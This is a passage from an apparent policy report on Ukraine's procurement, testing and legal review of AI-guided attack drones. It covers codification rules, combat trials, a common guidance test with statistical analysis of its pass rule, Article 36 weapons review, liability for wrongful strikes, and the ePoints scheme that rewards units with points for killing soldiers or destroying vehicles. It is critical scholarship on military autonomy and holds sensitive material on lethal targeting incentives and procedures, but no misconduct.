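Codification is more demanding, at least on paper. If a maker improves a codified product's performance or changes its contents, operating conditions or variants, the ministry's guide requires "type tests" of the changed product and then an amendment to the specifications. The guide's example is a drone whose range grows from 10 to 12 kilometres. It keeps its stock number, as does a drone with a better camera or a bigger battery. A drone with a different frame, more engines or a different purpose counts as a new product, and its maker has to codify it from the start.

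The guide doesn't mention software updates, so makers have to reason from its hardware examples. An update that increases lock-on distance, as NORDA's did, resembles the example of a longer range and should require a type test if the drone's specifications state a lock-on distance. Updates that enable the software to recognise a new kind of vehicle, or make a drone carry on instead of flying home when it loses its link, may not change any declared characteristic. Software that lets a drone search for its own targets could count as either a change of purpose or another improvement.

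Another rule in the guide makes "improvement" the more likely reading. A changed product keeps its stock number only if its characteristics have not become worse; otherwise, the maker has to codify a new product. A drone that finds its own targets does more than one that needs a pilot to mark them, so the added autonomy would look like an improvement. But a maker that shortened its drone's lock-on distance to protect civilians might have to codify the drone again if the rule is read literally.

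In type tests, the military representative used to agree the test programme, choose which items to test, take part in the tests and approve the report. Having an outsider choose the items kept makers from testing only their best ones. It is unclear how much of this still applies to drones. Under the guide, the representative must still approve every change to the specifications, but since March makers have approved the specifications themselves, and it would be odd if they still needed someone else's approval to amend them.

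Makers also have a practical reason to treat updates as too small to report. A firm that revised its software every week would have to file 52 notices of change a year for one product, each in two copies. The procedure was workable for artillery, whose design may stay the same for years, but it gives makers of guidance software an incentive to keep their specifications vague.

### Trials in combat

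Some products are too new to have much of a record. Fedorov said that until 2026 the ministry had no procedure for buying such a product just to try it out, and that innovations reached the troops unsystematically. Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) went further in *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism for the procurement* (2026), calling their arrival in combat units "uncontrolled".

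The Cabinet's answer was Resolution 489 of 10 April 2026, which created experimental combat use, the purchase of a new product in small numbers so that units can try it in battle. It covers new and upgraded weapons and their components, and Fedorov named software among the things the ministry could buy this way. Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the procedure in detail:

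1. The ministry collects problems that the forces have reported, along with products that might solve them.
2. It looks at each product's technical characteristics, the tactics or method of its use, the results of earlier tests or use, the number of items needed and the units that would try them.
3. It decides whether to buy. The product need not be codified.
4. The chosen units use the product in combat.
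5. A report on the results follows.
6. If the conclusion is positive, the forces can adopt the product more widely, and the ministry codifies it where necessary.

The report must assess whether the product has the characteristics its maker declared, whether it helps with the problem that prompted the purchase, and whether wider use and codification are feasible. Attachments may include photographs, video, audio, log files, radio intercepts, reconnaissance data and verified material from open sources.

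Asters mentions no questions about the product's autonomy level or about wrongful strikes, meaning strikes on civilians, protected persons or objects, or the attacker's own side. Its summary may be incomplete, but it is detailed enough to list the three countries with which a supplier must have no links (Russia, Belarus and Iran), so a mandatory check on target recognition would probably have appeared too. Asters also doesn't list the separate legal review that international law requires for new weapons as a step.

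Two parts of the procedure could cover autonomy indirectly. A truthful description of a drone's method of use would have to state whether a pilot marks the target. A log file could show when the software took over, what it locked on to and whether the pilot tried to call off the attack, provided the maker had programmed the drone to record these things and the record survived.

When officials codify a product or add it to the equipment tables, the resolution prohibits them from requiring documents that it does not list. The ban protects makers from arbitrary demands for paperwork, which officials could use to solicit bribes. It also seems to stop a conscientious official from requiring makers to provide a measured rate of false recognition, unless the Cabinet amends the resolution.

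The resolution's rules on money are much stricter. They cap the contractor's profit, require a price calculation together with an expert opinion or a valuation, and make the contractor responsible for an incorrect price. NACP reviewed the draft for corruption risks and objected that it didn't define the grounds on which the ministry would decide to buy a product, and the ministry corrected this. This suggests that an outside reviewer can tighten a fast procedure without stopping it, but NACP was looking for corruption and had no reason to ask about civilians.

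Combat is one of the best tests of whether a weapon works, because a trial at the front includes real jamming, bad weather, camouflage, decoys and tired crews. But a unit can learn only a limited amount from a small number of flights. Asters gives no minimum number, and if a unit reports eight hits in ten, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97% at the usual 95% confidence. Wrongful strikes are rarer than misses, so a short trial will usually contain none even if the software is dangerous. Units also have good reason to check whether a drone destroys Russian equipment, but less reason, in the middle of a battle, to find out what a stray one hit. These trials also use live explosives near a front where some civilians still live.

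### The common test of AI guidance

The third route was a common test set by the state. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 tested seven firms' automatic guidance systems in the same scenario, and InternetUA reported the results on 8 September 2026. The drones were multirotors larger than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kilograms. According to the ministry, each had to fly two kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

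The common test was an advance on the maker's certificate because the firms could not choose the task, all of them had to meet the same pass mark, and one failed. The ministry described it as the first large-scale test of automatic guidance under a single scenario.

How much a pass proves depends on how often a poor module would pass. Let *p* be the probability that a module hits on any one attempt, and assume the attempts are independent. A team can pass by hitting on both of its first two attempts, which has probability *p*², or by hitting on exactly one of the first two and then on the third, which has probability 2*p*²(1 − *p*). The total probability of passing is therefore 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

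| Chance of a hit on each attempt | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% |

A module that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing. One that hits only 14% of the time still passes about once in 20 tests, so at 95% confidence a single pass rules out only hit rates below roughly 14%. The seventh firm's failure is hardly more informative. If all seven modules hit 80% of the time, there would be a 54% chance of at least one failing, so the firm that failed may have had bad luck. The number of hits for each team would have been a little more informative, but the ministry did not publish it.

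The seven results are more informative together. If every module had hit half the time, six or more would have passed in only one such test out of 16. At a hit rate of 70%, the chance of this result rises to 53%, and at 80% to 84%. So the modules were probably good at this task overall, and the result is consistent with the 70–80% success rates that CSIS reported for drones with autonomous navigation. The test supports the claim that the technology works, but it is much less useful for distinguishing one firm's module from another's, which is what a buyer needs to do.

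#### What the test leaves out about wrong targets

The published scenario mentions only one vehicle, the target, and no civilian cars, decoys, friendly vehicles or passing traffic. If the target was alone on the range, a module that locks on to anything with wheels could have passed the test as easily as one that recognises armour.

Suppose, more generously, that there were other vehicles on the range and that a module made three attempts without choosing a wrong one. A module with a true error rate of *e* does this with probability (1 − *e*)³, which falls below 5% only when *e* exceeds 63%. Three perfect runs are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a module that picks the wrong target more often than the right one. If the team stopped after two hits, the upper bound on the error rate would be 78%. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would take about 299 runs without an error,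 or about 473 with one.

Even a 1% error rate may be too high. At that rate, a module that guided 10,000 attacks would choose the wrong target about 100 times. The number of those attacks that hit civilians would depend on where units used the module.

The published scenario also gives little detail about the other choices that make up a drone's autonomy. The ministry did not specify whether the pilot or the software had to find the vehicle. It did not report testing whether a pilot could call off the attack after lock-on, or what the drone did if its link failed before lock-on. The required distance of 500 metres is a quarter of NORDA's stated range, so a pass doesn't show that a drone can carry out longer, harder attacks. The ministry stressed that a human still decides on each strike, but the pass rule did not measure this.

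A pass also covers only the software version tested, and the ministry announced no requirement to repeat the test if a firm later changes its recognition model. The ministry did not say that a product must pass before the state will buy it. Seven of the more than 200 firms that make drones with AI took part.

Common tests may become more frequent. By November 2026 Brave1 and the ministry had also run range tests on reconnaissance drones from nine Ukrainian makers (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Міноборони та Brave1 випробували українські розвідувальні дрони на заміну Mavic*, 2026). These drones are used for surveillance, so their errors have less direct consequences.

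### Whether faster has to mean less demanding

The 2026 reforms sped up the procedure by reducing both waiting and checks. Firms no longer have to wait for a state customer to confirm a need or send the same documents to several offices, steps that tested nothing about the drone. But the government also made the procedure less demanding by giving up a military representative's approval of the specifications and the presence of somebody from outside the firm when a state buyer accepted its drones.

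Ukraine may have given up less than it seems by replacing its old procedure. Its anti-corruption programme had already called the old model of production control ineffective because it could not completely rule out the supply of defective weapons. By 30 October 2025 the authorities had fully or partly carried out only three of the 13 measures meant to fix this, according to NACP's *Summarized general information on the implementation of the program measures* (2025). The old procedure was slow, and it was not very strict about the errors that matter most with guidance software, because it too compared a drone with its maker's own claims.

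Resolution 489, by contrast, creates a faster official route that adds checks on new products that used to reach units through informal channels. Previously, nobody had to write a report on these products. Now the ministry has to give grounds for a purchase, and a report has to compare the product with what its maker declared.

The common test, too, could be much more demanding without taking months. In tests for wrong targets, the pilot can take back control just before impact, as in NORDA's demonstration, so the same drone can fly again. If each run takes ten minutes, 299 runs take about 50 hours. One team flying five hours a day could finish them in ten working days, the time the November rules allow for codifying a drone, and several teams could finish sooner. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its Iron Polygon service already gives makers access to military test ranges and research institutes.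 The ministry could also run the recognition software on recorded video first, then flight-test only the modules that do well.

Three hundred runs past the same two vehicles on a sunny afternoon wouldn't show how the software performs in snow, at dusk or against a new decoy, and a firm that updates its software weekly cannot spend ten days testing every version. The ministry would have to decide which updates matter enough to require new flights. To do that, it would need to know what each update changes, but at present the maker decides what to declare.

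The state is meanwhile rebuilding some of its own capacity to check weapons. Jurliga, a Ukrainian legal news service, reported that in 2026 the Cabinet approved the powers of a new state quality assurance body, which is to oversee defence products according to NATO standards. The March reform waived this kind of outside control for tactical drones, the weapons whose behaviour changes fastest. Unless the government narrows that exemption, the new inspectors will have no routine reason to examine these drones.

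## Legal review of weapons whose software keeps changing

A drone can meet its maker's specifications and still be unlawful to use. The legal weapons review, which is separate from codification, is meant to identify such drones before soldiers fly them. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires Ukraine to conduct this review. Ukraine has told the UN that the Ukrainian SSR ratified the protocol in August 1989.

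### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to review any new weapon or way of fighting that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the protocol or any other international rule that applies to that state. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a guide to these reviews in 2006.

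The words "some or all" matter for drones because one whose software confuses farm lorries with army lorries may be lawful over an empty stretch of the front but unlawful over a village. Reviewers can reject a poisoned weapon, by contrast, without asking where an army would use it. In *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (Articles of War, 2023), Ronald Alcala, who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, cites the ICRC's commentary, under which reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse. A recognition error in an ordinary attack still belongs in the review, because the crew is using the drone as intended.

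The list of stages also affects when the legal review must happen. On a plain reading, the ministry acquires a weapon even when it buys only 20 for units to try. Ukraine's rules on experimental combat use allow codification after such a trial, but the legal review must come before it because the trial consists of real attacks.

Article 36 binds only states, so NORDA Dynamics and The Fourth Law have no duty under it. W. Hays Parks, who was the US Army's weapon review authority from 1979 to 2003, concluded from the negotiating history that the review must take place at national level, for instance in the ministry of defence or foreign affairs. This also makes practical sense, because whether a drone is lawful depends partly on where the army means to fly it, which the maker may not know. A maker can hire its own lawyers and hand over its test data, but the state must still decide whether the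 weapon is lawful.

Codification determines whether the state can order and issue a product. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems*, the department that manages weapons over their life cycle is responsible for it. Suppose a maker declares that its drone attacks any vehicle inside a marked zone, and the drone does so every time. The drone would deserve its stock number, but a legal reviewer might forbid its use in any zone with a road that civilians drive on.

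### What is public about Ukraine's procedure

In a 2024 report on how it implements the laws of war, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine wrote that it was developing a "clear and comprehensive system" of legal review as part of acquiring weapons. A legal act would set out the procedure, and a commission of a lawyer, a doctor and a weapons specialist would follow it. The commission would first check the weapon against treaties that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, mines and incendiary weapons, and then against the general principles of the laws of war. At each stage it could reject the weapon or recommend how the forces may use it.

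Most AI-guided drones would pass the treaty stage quickly, because a quadcopter with an ordinary explosive charge raises few problems there. The difficult questions, such as whether the drone can be aimed at a military target and nothing else, come under the general principles. A doctor can judge what wounds a weapon causes, but the ministry's description doesn't require anyone on the commission to understand recognition software. The description also doesn't mention test data or a second review after a software update.

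The power to recommend how the forces may use a weapon is the most promising part of the plan. The commission could, for example, approve a module only for lock-on within 500 metres, or allow autonomous search only where there are no civilians. Ukraine has already attached conditions like these to cluster munitions. Its forces may use them only away from populated areas, and must register each use and mark the place on a map.

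No act adopting the review system appears to be public. Ukraine may have adopted one without publishing it, or the ministry's lawyers may review weapons case by case. A formal procedure would put Ukraine in a minority of states. Alcala gives nine examples of states that have one and calls them the exception.

A single commission would struggle with the workload. The ministry codified about nine models every working day in the first eight months of 2026. If three people reviewed them all together in an eight-hour day, they would have 53 minutes for each. The real load would be lighter, because many of these products are not weapons and others differ little from earlier ones. But the ministry described its plan in 2024, before the 2026 reforms made acquisition faster.

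#### Order 164

The ministry's main public rules on the laws of war are in Order 164 of 23 March 2017. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two of the ministry's lawyers, explain in *Ukraine's New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* (Articles of War, 2025) that such orders contain detailed rules that the armed forces must obey. The order is addressed to service members and employees of the armed forces, not to engineers at private manufacturers.

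The legal definition of a military objective is hard for recognition software to apply. An object can become a lawful target through its nature, location, purpose or use, provided that destroying it gives a military advantage in the circumstances. A camera can show a vehicle's shape and perhaps its markings, but often not whether a lorry is carrying shells or potatoes. A model could therefore recognise lorries perfectly without establishing which ones are lawful targets.

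In 2024 the ministry was preparing a new version of the order, with a section on cyberattacks. *Application of the norms of international humanitarian law during armed conflict* (Voluiko, 2026), a research report from an institute of Ukraine's National Guard, still recommended updating the instruction, so the old version was probably in force when the researchers finished their work.

#### The 2025 guidelines

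The drone guidelines published by Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation, have a weaker status. Geneva Call's *Resources* lists the booklet as training and dissemination material. Crews must obey the treaties and the order that the booklet restates, but its additional advice on autonomy is not binding.

The booklet takes its definition of an unmanned system from Ukrainian military doctrine. It covers any weapon or equipment that can carry out tasks autonomously, by remote control or according to a preset plan, so it includes every drone with a guidance module. The booklet recommends an Article 36 review only for autonomous systems, a narrower class that arguably leaves out modules that follow a target marked by a pilot. Article 36 itself makes no exception for these modules, so the state may have to review them anyway.

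The booklet says commanders should, where feasible, have two independent sources confirm a target before an attack. They should also record the legal reasons for choosing it, report suspected violations and protect anyone who reports one. Operators should identify the target again in real time, stop if in doubt, and store the video, telemetry and control commands. For autonomous systems, the booklet also calls for special training, extra reconnaissance and a "controlled environment", meaning a place where the crew knows how many civilians are present, can keep watching and can intervene.

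Makers get no instructions, although several recommendations depend on what makers do. Crews can check before launch that a drone has a way to neutralise itself and protection against hacking, but they can't add these features to encrypted software. Relying on crews has another weakness, since Geneva Call found that combatants vary widely in how well they understand the laws of war, partly because the armed forces mobilised so many civilians so quickly.

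### One module, two changes

Suppose a small firm builds a guidance module for a light quadcopter. The pilot marks a vehicle and the software follows it for the last 500 metres. A recognition model outlines armoured vehicles on the pilot's screen, but only as suggestions.

The state might first ask whether the module is a weapon, since it contains no explosive. Alcala cites two law professors, Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt, who argue that equipment not designed for attacks is not a weapon system, even if it is an ordinary lorry fitted with a rocket launcher. Their argument would exempt a hobby drone from review at the time of purchase, but hardly a module built to steer explosives into vehicles. It makes sense to review the module and the quadcopter together. At this point the state knows what it is reviewing, because it is about to buy it. Suppose the reviewers approve the combination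 on condition that a pilot marks every target.

#### A unit fits it to another drone

A unit's technicians then move the module to a larger drone that carries ten times as much explosive. Alcala would require a new national review if a modification changes a weapon's mission, purpose or performance so much that it is no longer the weapon the state reviewed. He would not require one for a shell that modestly extends a howitzer's range, but he would for a shell altered to scatter submunitions.

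Another light quadcopter would probably not need a new review under this test. The larger drone probably would, because its blast could kill people the reviewers had assumed were at a safe distance. The technicians know about the change, and other units may soon too. Alcala quotes a report that Ukrainian drone units share modifications in chat groups and use them "with little oversight". The ministry and the two makers may not hear about the change.

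Alcala proposes that a military lawyer in the field decide whether a modification needs a national review. Article 82 of the protocol already obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. This is a good idea for hardware, because an adviser near the front is more likely than an official in Kyiv to hear about a modified drone. But the adviser can't tell whether the drone is still the same weapon without knowing what the original reviewers approved and on what conditions. The ministry would have to send those conditions out with the module.

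#### The maker sends an update

A month later the firm sends an update that outlines lorries as well as armoured vehicles. This may add only one label to a list in the code, but it matters legally because many civilians drive lorries, and a tired pilot may trust the outline. The module's purpose has also widened from destroying armour to attacking supplies. Under Alcala's test, the update probably needs a new review, even though a pilot still marks every target.

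There would be little doubt if the update also let the drone pick a lorry by itself after losing its link. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, works through such a case in *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, using the reported 2024 test near Bakhmut. Anyone who plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Sari argues that if the drone chooses the target after launch, its crew can't have finished verifying it, so the software must be able to do the rest. The software must also be able to assess whether the harm to civilian property would be excessive, or at least detect the risk and abort the attack.

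If the new class of target were people, the software would also have to recognise soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, because they are not lawful targets. Sari asks whether sending out drones that can't recognise surrender amounts to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law forbids. If so, deploying them is unlawful even when nobody tries to surrender. An update that adds people to the target list therefore needs a much stricter review than one that adds lorries.

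Sari allows for an easier case. If the crew has made sure before launch that there are no civilians in the area, the drone doesn't need to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because the crew has already done so. Much of the front is nearly empty of civilians, so a reviewer could realistically set this condition, but it wouldn't protect soldiers who surrender.

The maker knows exactly what the update does. The crew may notice new outlines on the screen, but it can't read the encrypted code, and the ministry depends on what the maker chooses to tell it. The unit's lawyer may not hear of the change either, because no soldier has modified anything. Alcala was writing in early 2023, mainly about commercial drones and grenades to which soldiers had attached 3D-printed fins. Unlike those fins, a software update doesn't change how a drone looks.

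#### When small updates add up

Judging each update by itself would miss gradual change. By the fifth version of its software, NORDA had increased its modules' attack distance fivefold. Four updates that each added 50% would have been enough, and each might have looked like a modest extension. The obvious remedy is to compare every update with the version the state last reviewed instead of the previous version.

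Some updates don't change any declared feature. A firm may retrain its model to cope with winter camouflage while keeping the same range and list of targets. The new model could still mistake civilian vehicles for military ones more often than the old one, and neither a lawyer nor a pilot could tell by looking at it. A reviewer could approve the module on the condition that its rate of false recognition doesn't exceed a set maximum. After each retraining, the maker would measure that rate again using images that the state had kept secret. The lawyer would need to see the module again only if it failed this test or the maker wanted to change one of the approved limits.

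### How quickly a review can be done

For many weapons, the main objection to these reviews, that they take too much time, is weak. Alcala argues that reviews don't have to be burdensome as long as officials conduct them systematically and to a minimum standard. Parks knew of no backlog caused by the American reviews. In urgent cases he could give an oral opinion on a weapon his office had reviewed before, followed by a written one within a day or two. At that speed, a review would fit easily into the ten working days that Ukraine now allows for codifying a drone.

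Parks was describing his own office, and his oral opinions drew on earlier reviews. A lawyer who already knows a shell can understand a new fuse from a description, but a description of recognition software doesn't reveal how often the software is wrong. The lawyer may need only an hour, but somebody has to test the software first. Most of the delay in a serious review of AI guidance would therefore come from gathering evidence, and a state that routinely collected error rates could make its legal decisions quickly.

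Cyber operations offer a looser model of legal review. Most of the experts who drafted the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to international law in cyberspace, thought that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review before the use of a cyber capability. Biller and Schmitt warn that the speed of such operations could still prevent a meaningful review. Drone updates are slower. If a firm revises its software weekly, a lawyer who is told of each change has several days to review it.

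Fast reviews can also become a formality, a risk that Alcala says less about. This happens if approval takes ten minutes and nobody has ever refused it. A systematic procedure needs at least a written question, some evidence and a record of the answer, so that somebody can later check whether the reviewer had grounds for that answer.

Alcala points out that requiring permission before anyone modifies a weapon could stifle the improvisation that helped Ukraine slow Russia's first offensive. He distinguishes this from requiring approval before the modified weapon is used. Technicians could then still experiment freely in a workshop, and a lawyer would review the modified drone before anyone used it against a person.

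### Who is responsible for a wrongful strike

Suppose the updated module outlines a farmer's lorry, the pilot marks it and the drone kills the driver. This is a wrongful strike in the sense used here, but not necessarily a violation of the laws of war. Attackers must take feasible precautions, which Order 164 defines as those practicable given the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. A crew that took them and made an honest mistake may not have broken any rule.

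An operator who carries out an unlawful attack may be criminally responsible. According to Geneva Call, typical violations include deliberate attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. A pilot who saw a family climb into a lorry and marked it as a target anyway cannot use the software's outline of the lorry as a defence. It is much harder to blame a pilot who had a blurred picture, two seconds to decide and a module that had made no mistakes all week.

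A commander is responsible for unlawful orders and for failing to act on violations that he or she knew about or should have known about. The second responsibility matters when software is faulty. After the first strike on a farm lorry, the commander might plausibly plead ignorance, but that plea is much weaker if three crews have reported the same error and the commander keeps using the module on a busy road. Units therefore need to share error reports, so that each brigade learns about faults found in the others.

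Ukraine is responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces, whoever wrote the software. If the state never reviewed the module, it also breached Article 36 before the flight began, and would have done so even if every strike had hit a military target. A favourable review would not make a later unlawful attack lawful.

The maker is liable mainly under its contract, for what it declared in its certificate. The certificate does not transfer the duty of review to the firm, and Ukraine could not defend an unlawful strike by citing it. If the maker had met every specification it promised, the state would still be responsible for the violation and would have no claim against the firm. An engineer who knowingly helped with an unlawful attack might face criminal charges, but an ordinary programming error is far from knowing assistance.

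#### Does autonomy leave nobody responsible?

Many critics of autonomous weapons say that nobody can be held to account when a machine decides. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) set out this argument in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*. They write that it makes no sense to hold a weapon responsible for what it does, and that using AI for value judgements could mean legal and moral responsibility no longer coincide. They add that complex systems can behave in ways that nobody programmed or can readily explain.

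The state remains responsible for its forces' violations however autonomous the weapon was, and the people who decided to launch it can still be blamed even though a machine can't. The claim that nobody is responsible is therefore wrong if taken literally. On Sari's analysis, if people send out a drone to choose its own targets and it can't verify them, the attack violates the law because of a decision made before take-off.

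A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. Criminal responsibility usually depends on what a particular person knew or intended, and in the sequence above, that knowledge was divided among people who may never speak to each other. The engineer knew that the update added lorries but not that the unit had moved the module to a larger drone. The technicians knew about the drone but not the update. The pilot saw only an outline. Each might have acted reasonably, and a court might convict nobody. This can happen even with a human in the loop, so it has as much to do with dividing work on a weapon between small firms and improvising units as with autonomy.

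In its 2024 report, the ministry defends attack drones partly because they provide an "opportunity to amend (or deny) the mission in real time". This is an advantage over artillery, but the crew loses it if the link fails after lock-on. The crew may then also stop receiving the video that an investigator would need.

Records could narrow the gap. The Geneva Call booklet recommends a log of each mission's date, place, military objective, munitions and results, but doesn't list the software version. Without that entry, an investigator who found three strikes on farm lorries in one month would struggle to tell whether the crews had been careless or a software update had been faulty.

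## Buying by combat results: ePoints, Brave1 Market and automatic demand

Ukrainian crews film their strikes, and since 2024 the state has rewarded units with equipment for the strikes they can prove. In March 2026 the defence ministry ordered that combat data determine which makers' drones it buys. The footage is a far larger record of how drones perform in battle than any test range could produce. Because the scheme rewards hits, it also gives makers a strong reason to build whatever achieves them.

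### From a strike to an order

Ukrainian units earn ePoints for verified results and spend them on equipment. On 19 July 2025, a Ukrainian drone dived at two Russian soldiers on a motorcycle. They were worth up to 24 points to the operator's regiment, according to *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (Barker, 2025).

To claim ePoints, a unit uploads its evidence to DELTA, the armed forces' battle management software, which combines drone video, satellite feeds and reports from troops into one picture of the front. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* reports that every claim needs at least two videos. In *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025), a drone pilot explains that the attacking drone films its approach, but its video ends at or before the impact, so a second drone has to film the result.

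Brave1 specialists then check the footage, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). BBC reporters met some of these analysts in Kyiv for *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The analysts review thousands of claims a day and sort them into "hit" and "destroyed", which earn different amounts. Ukraine recorded 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, or about 8,300 a day.

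The unit spends its points on Brave1 Market, the state's online catalogue of military technology. In August 2026 units could buy about 1,100 products with points, according to Delo.ua's *За рік роботи маркетплейсу Brave1 Market військові замовили зброї на один мільярд*. The Defence Procurement Agency signs the contract and pays the maker. An item in stock takes about a week to arrive, whereas in June 2025 the commander of one drone company told Shevko that her unit had been waiting for its drones since January.

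Units can also use points to buy some small attack drones that the ministry has not codified. The Defence Procurement Agency's *Як виробникам доєднатись до маркетплейсу зброї DOT-Chain Defence*, a guide for makers, lists other documents for these drones, including a certificate of conformity and the record of a joint trial. A drone can therefore build a combat record before the ministry codifies it.

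### What each target is worth

The government classifies the full list of values, but officials and commanders have disclosed many of them.

| Result | Points | When the value applied |
|---|---|---|
| Infantryman killed | 2, then 6, then 12 | from August 2024, October 2024 and May 2025 |
| Infantryman wounded | 8 | October 2025 |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 | October 2025 |
| Drone pilot wounded | 15 | October 2025 |
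| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | October 2025 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 2025 and 2026 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | 2025 and 2026 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50, later up to 70 | June and October 2025 |
| Jet-powered Shahed hit by a small air defence unit | five times the value of an ordinary Shahed | from December 2026 |

Most of these figures come from Barker. The Washington Post says the increase to 12 points came in autumn 2025, but Shevko was already discussing it in June, so Barker's date of May is more likely correct.

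Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) equates the National Guard's 1.7 million points with $195 million, which made a point worth about $115 in November 2026. At that rate, a unit earns roughly $1,400 worth of equipment for killing an infantryman and $4,600 worth for destroying a tank. The pilot gets no money. Russia pays its soldiers cash bonuses, such as $12,000 for capturing a Leopard tank, according to Barker.

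The Cabinet sets the point values and changes them when it wants units to aim at different targets. The most recent change concerns the Geran-4 and Geran-5, jet-powered versions of the Shahed attack drone. In December 2026, the ministry announced that the Cabinet had amended the resolution governing the scheme, Ukrinform reported. According to RBC-Ukraine, the new reward is meant to encourage units to use fast interceptors and autonomous gun turrets.

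Other rewards also favour autonomy. By October 2025 units could earn points for destroying targets with AI guidance. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) reports that the guidance software also recommends targets. In spring 2026 the ministry added a multiplier for innovative use of unmanned systems, along with points for snipers, mobile air defence crews and army aviation. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Updated e-Points system* announces the multiplier but does not give its size or define "innovative". A unit may therefore earn more for the same target by using software for more of the attack, and the ministry has announced no matching bonus for crews that do more of it themselves.

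The government can also use points to reward restraint. Capturing a soldier earns 120 points, ten times as many as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange the prisoner for one of its own captured soldiers.

### Growth, and a second marketplace with ratings

In early November 2025 The Guardian reported that 400 drone units were taking part, up from 95 in August. Shevko had already counted more than 420 units in June, so the figure of 95 probably covers only units that had moved to the updated scheme, which the government connected to Brave1 Market on 1 August. By April 2026 about 95% of drone units had joined, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Over 181,000 drones, EW systems and other equipment delivered to front* (2026).

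By October 2025 units had used points to order more than 80,000 drones and electronic warfare systems, worth $96 million. By August 2026 the total value had passed $1 billion, and by November the marketplace had delivered more than 774,000 items.

That is still a small part of what Ukraine spends. A billion dollars was about 45 billion hryvnias at the time, so a year of orders with points came to about 13% of the 333.6 billion hryvnias in drone contracts that the state signed in the first half of 2026.

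Units can also order from DOT-Chain Defence, a marketplace run by the Defence Procurement Agency, where they spend budgets instead of points. It offers nearly 1,200 products, all codified, from 300 makers (Kryzhanivska 2026, *Drone Marketplace*). The ministry had planned to buy 70% of its drones there in 2026 (Ukrinform, *Drones for Armed Forces to be purchased through DOT Chain Defence*). Kryzhanivska found in November that traditional central purchasing was still far larger than buying by units, so the plan seems to have fallen short.

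Since October 2025, units have been able to rate the drones they order there on a scale of one to five. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The military can now submit ratings and feedback on drones* (2025) suggests that reviewers comment on practical matters such as ease of use, build quality and resistance to jamming. At first only the military could read the reviews, but manufacturers were to get access later.

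Reviews can reveal faults that hit counts miss. A crew whose drone ignored a command to break off might warn other units, and a crew whose drone turned on its own side certainly would. Reviews are less useful for protecting civilians. If a drone lost its link and hit a farmer's lorry, the crew may never find out what it hit and might still give the drone five stars.

### The order on automatic demand

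Before 2026, officials could ask for drones by name. NACP, the anti-corruption agency, had warned that this practice and officials' wide discretion over what the forces needed invited abuse. An official could write a request that only one firm could meet. NACP recommended basing requests on product performance data and on feedback from units.

Fedorov's order of March 2026 followed that advice. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence changes approach to drone procurement* describes the procedure. Units tell the General Staff what they need, and the General Staff compiles a list of technical requirements without brands or manufacturers. A ranking based on combat data then determines which products the state should buy to meet them. The ministry calls this automatic demand.

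The ranking draws on five digital systems. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Moves to Data-Driven Drone Purchases Using Battlefield Analytics* explains what each contributes:

- the ePoints records cover targets struck and the success of missions;
- DOT-Chain records what units buy with their own budgets;
- Brave1 Market adds purchases and use of equipment across units;
- DELTA supplies analysis of operations and of how units use their resources;
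- Mission Control, a system for recording drone operations, collects data on flights and strikes in real time.

The order reserves 80% of the money for products that these data show to be effective. The other 20% goes to new products for trial in combat, so makers with no record can also sell. If the split applied to all drone contracts in the first half of 2026, about $6 billion would have gone to proven products. The ranking's criteria therefore matter far more to a maker than any grant from Brave1.

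The case for the order is good. Fedorov complained of a "zoo" of ineffective drones that soldiers had to modify themselves in the trenches. A drone that can't hit anything wastes money and may get its crew killed. Automatic ranking also makes bribery harder.

But the order also takes away officials' discretion to avoid a module they think is unsafe, much as the codification reform did when it dropped the confirmation of need. Under automatic demand, a safety concern can affect purchases only if it shows up in the data or is written into the General Staff's technical requirements. The requirements seem the easier route. Without naming a brand, the General Staff could require a working abort command, a record of every lock-on or a second confirmation by the pilot, and products without these features would be excluded before the ranking. The ministry did not say in its announcement whether any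 requirement covers these features.

### Whether mistakes count

Neither the ministry's announcement nor Kyiv Post's account says that wrongful strikes lower a product's rank. The ministry has not published the formula, so it might include such a penalty, but the only data it has named are on hits, flights and purchases.

Under the ePoints rules that officials have described, a crew that realises it has hit a civilian car neither gains nor loses points, and has no reason to upload the video. If the crew believes the car was military, it may claim the points, and an analyst looking at the same blurred picture may agree. The wrongful strike then improves the module's record, and the video may be used to train other recognition software.

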